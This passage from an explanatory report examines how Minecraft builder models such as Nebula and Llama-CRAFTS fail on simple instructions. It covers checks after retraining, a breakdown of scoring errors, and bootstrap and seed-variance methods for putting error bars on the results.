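Much task-oriented dialogue, such as planning a trip, involves no spatial reasoning. The system fills in details like the destination and the date, then looks up the options. Once it has understood a request like "a table for two at seven", it has little left to calculate. If a model trained on long, rambling conversations failed on that request, the wording would be a more likely cause than a missing skill.

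Semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal command that a computer can run, could help separate the effect of wording from the effect of task difficulty. CraftAssist, a Minecraft project from Facebook, pairs both crowdworkers' instructions and program-generated instructions with commands in the same formal language. A tester could train a parser on the crowdworkers' sentences and test it on generated sentences that call for the same commands. Any drop would come from the wording, because the commands would be identical. Training on the generated sentences and testing on the human ones would show whether the problem is worse in one direction.

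### Larger models and prompted models

Yang and colleagues also tested 19 general-purpose models on their pairs without any further training. The results for instruction following include these:

| Model | Hard version | Easy version | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.0 | 87.7 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.4 | 84.2 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 74.7 | 86.7 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.6 | 78.5 | 87.9 |
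| Llama-2-7B | 26.6 | 43.7 | 75.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 12.1 | 29.9 | 60.0 |

All 19 models did better on the easy versions than on the hard ones in all three subjects, so none had Nebula's problem of scoring lower on a simpler set than on a more complex one. They still failed some easy questions. GPT-4 Turbo's consistency of 91.8% means that when it had solved the hard version of a question, it would fail the easy version about one time in twelve.

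Yang and colleagues found slips that a careless person might make among GPT-4's mistakes in mathematics. It used Thursday's figure instead of Tuesday's, started counting from day one instead of day zero, and kept calculating after reaching the right answer because the question included an unnecessary number. Nebula's failure to build a single diamond is different because Nebula seems never to have had that skill.

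These models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models. Within the group, stronger models tended to be more consistent, which suggests that newer ones make fewer of these mistakes. But the 2026 tests of exact word counts showed that wording still affects capable models.

High scores on hard benchmarks don't rule out the failure. Kordi and colleagues warn that tests made up entirely of very hard problems, including the AIME mathematics competition, are poor evidence of how a model handles easier ones. Their evidence comes from small models with narrow training, so it may overstate the risk for broadly trained models. Anyone planning to use a model for simple requests still has good reason to test it on such requests.

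Unlike Nebula, a prompted model also learns the task from a description and perhaps some worked examples, without any change to its parameters. Jayannavar and colleagues report that GPT-4, with examples in its prompt, scored 39.0 under strict F1 on the original human Minecraft test set, against 39.2 for Nebula. Although the two were practically equal on human games, they may differ on synthetic ones, because GPT-4 had seen a huge number of short, clear instructions in its general training and was not then fine-tuned to imitate human Builders.

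A current model could be run on the 3,270 synthetic test items without further training. The prompt would have to include the Builder pose and the blocks on the board, or the model would lack the same information as Nebula. If it matched Nebula on the human games and did far better on the synthetic ones, the narrow training on human games would be a likely cause of Nebula's failure. If it failed on both, weak spatial reasoning would be the more likely cause.

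### Estimating the risk in a new task

The most useful cheap test is to score the original model on simple requests before fine-tuning it, then again afterwards. Both scores are necessary, because they separate two failures that look the same at the end:

| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model never had the skill, and the training data didn't teach it |
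| High | Low | Training damaged a skill the model had, as with the easy questions in BBH |
| High | High | The failure hasn't occurred on these requests |

A low first score may only mean that the model doesn't know the output format, so the tester should explain the format and give a few examples in the prompt. The test also won't work for a network like the GRU, which can't perform any task before training.

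The risk is highest when a task resembles Minecraft in the first row, where the original model is poor at the skill, the human examples can often be answered without it, and a plain request requires it. Reading fifty training examples with the latest instruction covered, and trying to guess each answer from the rest, gives some idea of whether the second condition holds. If the guesses are right most of the time, a model can learn to do the same.

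To separate the effect of wording from that of difficulty, the tester can fill in all four cells of the table at the start of this section. People and a program each write the same simple and complex requests, so every request exists in both styles. If each cell has 100 items, and a model gets 80% of the human-worded simple requests right but 50% of the template versions, the gap is 30 points with a standard error of about 6. A test of this size can therefore detect a failure as large as the one in Minecraft, and it is small enough to run before anyone builds a simulator.

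## Checking that the repair is real

Jayannavar and colleagues tried to repair the failure by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on both human and synthetic games and adding the Builder pose and a list of the standing blocks to its input. The resulting model, Llama-CRAFTS, scores between 82 and 92 on the three synthetic test sets, while Nebula scores between 32 and 50. But the same simulators produced the synthetic training games and the test games, so these scores don't show how well Llama-CRAFTS would follow the same requests if they were worded differently.

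A programmer could get a high score without any machine learning. A parser could match each sentence to its template, read off the colour, direction and reference block, and use the simulator's own geometry to find the cell. It would score close to 100 on all three sets but fail on an instruction outside those templates, such as a request to copy the red ring in blue. Llama-CRAFTS may be far more flexible than this parser, but a test with the same templates can't show it. The high scores do require some spatial skill, because the structures are new and a sentence pattern alone doesn't determine a cell.

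### Five checks after retraining

| Check | What a good result would rule out | Reported in *BAP v2*? |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | The synthetic games made the model worse at its original task | Yes |
| Synthetic games with new target structures | The model memorised the training structures | Yes |
| The same requests in new templates | The model learned only the sentence patterns | No |
| A simulator left out of training | The model learned only the kinds of game it practised | Not for a model trained on both human and synthetic games |
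| Short, clear instructions written by people | The skill works only with program-written language | No |

Llama-CRAFTS passes the check on human games, with an overall F1 of 53.0 against Nebula's 47.0. The GRU baseline also improved after training on both kinds of game, from 27.3 to 30.3. However, a model's average could rise while it gets worse at instructions that the simulated Architects never give, such as those that ask for a copy of an existing part or call a structure a chicken. To find such losses, a tester can list the items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, then look for what they have in common.

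A steady score on the human games is also weak evidence of a wider repair. According to Nebula's model card, reposted by AlphaNeural, the version that also trained on one-line commands has a similar F1 score to the original on those games, so the extra data did not noticeably harm or improve performance there.

The way the training mix was chosen may slightly inflate the score on human games. Jayannavar and colleagues tried many combinations of the three synthetic sets and kept the one that scored best on human games. They don't say whether they compared scores on the development items or the test items. If they used the test items, part of the chosen mix's score is luck. Among ten equally good mixes whose scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

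A tester can check for dependence on the templates by comparing scores on the same items in old and new wording, changing ordinary verbs as well as spatial phrases. In *MineCEraft*, Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 723 construction tasks in Minecraft. Replacing "build" with "create" or "construct" changed some models' results, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got more materials and shapes right with "construct". Technical terms caused less trouble, and models did no worse with an abbreviation such as SOMD, for "slab on metal deck", than with a plain explanation.

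In the left-out simulator test, the tester trains a model on the human games and two of the three synthetic sets, then tests it on the third. The whole-shape set is the best one to leave out, because the other two closely resemble each other. The GRU scores 19.1 on whole shapes after human-only training and 68.8 after training on everything. If a GRU trained without whole shapes scored 25, it would show only 12% of that improvement, and most of the repair would depend on practising that kind of game. A score of 60 would be 82% of the improvement. The tester should replace the missing items with extra ones from the other two sets, so that the model doesn't do worse just because it had less training data.

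The cleaned human test set already contains some short, clear human instructions. A tester could select items whose latest message is complete on its own and asks for a single block or row. If there are too few, volunteers can look at pictures of the board before and after a simulated turn and type the instruction they would give. They shouldn't see the template sentence, or many will rephrase it. A second volunteer should then follow each instruction to confirm that it leads to the intended blocks.

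Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of Llama-CRAFTS or a successor. The work is recent, and Underline (2026), a site that hosts conference talks, lists its ACL presentation for 5 July 2026. *MineCEraft* is the closest in subject, but it shares two authors with *BAP v2*, and its main results don't include Llama-CRAFTS. Its tasks would also suit that model badly, because they use the full range of Minecraft materials and forbid floating blocks.

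The best of the four models in those results, GPT-5 mini, completed 39.6% of the tasks, while two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering completed about 90% of a 25-task subset. These figures are weak evidence of how well models follow plain instructions, because a building also had to meet safety and planning requirements. Lee and colleagues' scoring method would still be useful for volunteers' instructions, because their program checks whether a structure has the required material, shape and size, so any correct answer can pass.

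### What Llama-CRAFTS gained on human games

Jayannavar and colleagues give the component scores for both models on the cleaned human test set:

| Items | Model | Type | Colour | Location | Shape | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board | Nebula | 92.6 | 92.0 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 74.2 |
| Empty board | Llama-CRAFTS | 94.7 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 85.8 | 80.3 |
| Blocks on the board | Nebula | 78.8 | 77.6 | 44.3 | 57.1 | 43.5 |
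| Blocks on the board | Llama-CRAFTS | 80.8 | 79.5 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 49.4 |
| All | Nebula | 80.4 | 79.2 | 47.7 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| All | Llama-CRAFTS | 82.4 | 81.2 | 53.8 | 62.4 | 53.0 |

An action can count as correct overall only if its type and colour are right too. The overall score therefore can't exceed the colour score, which can't exceed the type score. This lets us divide up the points that each model loses:

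| Reason for the loss | Nebula | Llama-CRAFTS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of placements or removals (100 − type) | 19.6 | 17.6 |
| Wrong colour (type − colour) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Right type and colour, wrong cell (colour − overall) | 32.2 | 28.2 |
| Total | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Four of the six points gained come from choosing better cells, the skill the synthetic games were meant to teach. But Llama-CRAFTS still loses 28.2 points because of wrong cells, only about an eighth less than Nebula loses.

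Shape F1, which ignores where an answer is, rises by only 2.6 points across all cases. On an empty board, it rises by 4.9 points and the overall score by 6.1, so much of the gain there comes from building better shapes. When the board already has blocks on it, shape F1 rises by 2.3 points and the overall score by 5.9, so most of that gain must come from putting the blocks in the right place or turning them the right way.

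Llama-CRAFTS still loses almost 20 points on an empty board, where there is no earlier structure to misread. With blocks on the board, it scores 49.4, far below its scores on the synthetic games. The comparison with Nebula can't show how much of the gain comes from the synthetic games, because Llama-CRAFTS also receives the Builder pose and the list of blocks.

### Three answers from the two models

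Llama-CRAFTS correctly places the red block one cell below and one cell to the left of the last block, while Nebula put it two cells directly below the last block. If the last block is at (0, 5, 0) and the Builder's yaw is 0°, the correct cell is (1, 4, 0) and Nebula's is (0, 3, 0).

Without the pose, Nebula couldn't determine which way was left. But "below" means the same thing from every viewpoint, so the missing pose doesn't explain why Nebula went down two cells instead of one.

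In another game, the Architect wants a vertical 3 × 3 red square. Four of its blocks are already there, three along the bottom and one above them, so five are missing. Llama-CRAFTS adds eight blocks because it builds a complete square on top of the bottom row instead of including that row. Five of the eight are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 5 / (8 + 5) = 0.77. Nebula also adds eight blocks but lays its square flat. Only two are in the right cells, so its F1 is 0.31.

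The scoring works less well when an answer shows partial understanding. One Architect asks for a diagonal line of four blocks inside a ring, from top left to bottom right. Nebula places three disconnected blocks inside the ring. Llama-CRAFTS places four blocks in a straight line along the inside of the top edge, plus one block outside the bottom right corner.

| | Nebula | Llama-CRAFTS |
|---|---|---|
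| Blocks placed | 3 | 5 |
| Overall F1 | 0 | 2 × 1 / (5 + 4) = 0.22 |
| Shape F1 | 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57 | 2 × 1 / (5 + 4) = 0.22 |

Shape F1 puts Nebula well ahead of Llama-CRAFTS because two of Nebula's scattered blocks can be moved onto the diagonal together, while a straight line can match at most one cell of a diagonal. Yet Llama-CRAFTS built a line, and its extra block near the bottom right suggests that it made some use of that phrase too. Jayannavar and colleagues think its answer shows at least a partial grasp of "line", which none of the scores reflect.

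The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their measures, so they don't show how often each kind of mistake occurs. They decided against having people judge the answers because clear grading rules were hard to write and many comparisons were ambiguous. A smaller study could still help. Judges could compare answers on a random sample of items where the models differ, without knowing which model gave which answer, and could call a tie.

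### Chance in the choice of games

Anyone with the models' saved answers could calculate the error bars that *BAP v2* lacks. The calculation has to account for correlation between items from the same game. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes, in which a group of items counts as one observation if they all succeed or fail together, and as separate observations if they are unrelated.

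The bootstrap handles this by drawing whole games at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set. Some games then appear several times and others not at all. If w_g is the number of times game g appears, m_g is the model's number of correct net actions in it, and a_g and h_g are the model's and the human's total net actions, the score for that draw is:

F1 = 2 Σ w_g · m_g / Σ w_g · (a_g + h_g)

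The tester calculates this for both models with the same draw, takes the difference and repeats the process thousands of times. Here is an invented test set of three games, in which both models make as many net actions as the human:

| Game | Human net actions | Correct, old model | Correct, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 21 |
| C | 30 | 18 | 19 |

On all three games, the scores are 48.3 and 53.3, a difference of 5.0 points. Drawing B, B and C gives a difference of 2.3, and drawing A, A and B gives 6.9. The middle 95% of the differences across draws gives an interval for the improvement. If it excludes zero, the choice of games is unlikely to explain the improvement. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of language models with misleading context, uses the same weighting with 10,000 draws from 489 groups of questions.

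Resampling single items would usually make the interval too narrow. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares models' research ideas in 200 groups of six pairs, found that resampling groups instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11–27%. The ranking of the models stayed the same. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

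design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. The human test items come from roughly 130 games, judging by the corpus average, so the cleaned set has about nine items per game. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.8 and the interval would be 34% wider.

Several games also share each target structure, so resampling targets would be a stricter test, but the test set probably has fewer than 40 targets. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, because standard errors tend to be too small with fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns of similar problems in small evaluations and offers a Bayesian model of the groups as an alternative.

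The rise from 74.2 to 80.3 on empty-board items is less certain than the overall gain, because there is only about one such item per game and each score therefore has a standard error of three or four points. The component table also contains fifteen differences between the models, so some may look important by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can resample whole groups and correct for the number of comparisons.

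### Chance in the training runs

The bootstrap leaves out variation between training runs, which can be larger than the sampling error it measures. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Sampling error from the 1,000 test questions was ±3.4 points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported a similar spread across five seeds on one standard language task, with a variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

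Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of runs each model needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, when runs vary with standard deviation σ, the number is:

n ≥ 2 · [(1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ]²

The two copies of Nebula scored 50.1 and 47.0 on the human games, which suggests a σ of about 2.2, although their settings may have differed. Detecting a six-point improvement would then take three runs of each model, or twelve if σ were 4.4.

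The size of Llama-CRAFTS's improvement also depends on which copy of Nebula it is compared with. It is 6.0 points ahead of the new copy but only 2.9 ahead of the published one. With a standard deviation of 2.2, confirming a difference of 2.9 points would take thirteen runs of each model.

The scores of the other Llama models in *BAP v2* make it less likely that the improvement on human games is pure luck. The three models that lacked the synthetic games, the Builder pose or both scored 47.0, 47.6 and 47.8 on the human games, while the two that had the synthetic games and the pose scored 52.5 and 53.0. These aren't repeated runs of the same setup, but the gap between the groups is much larger than the differences within them. The improvement is therefore probably real, though it could be closer to three points than six.
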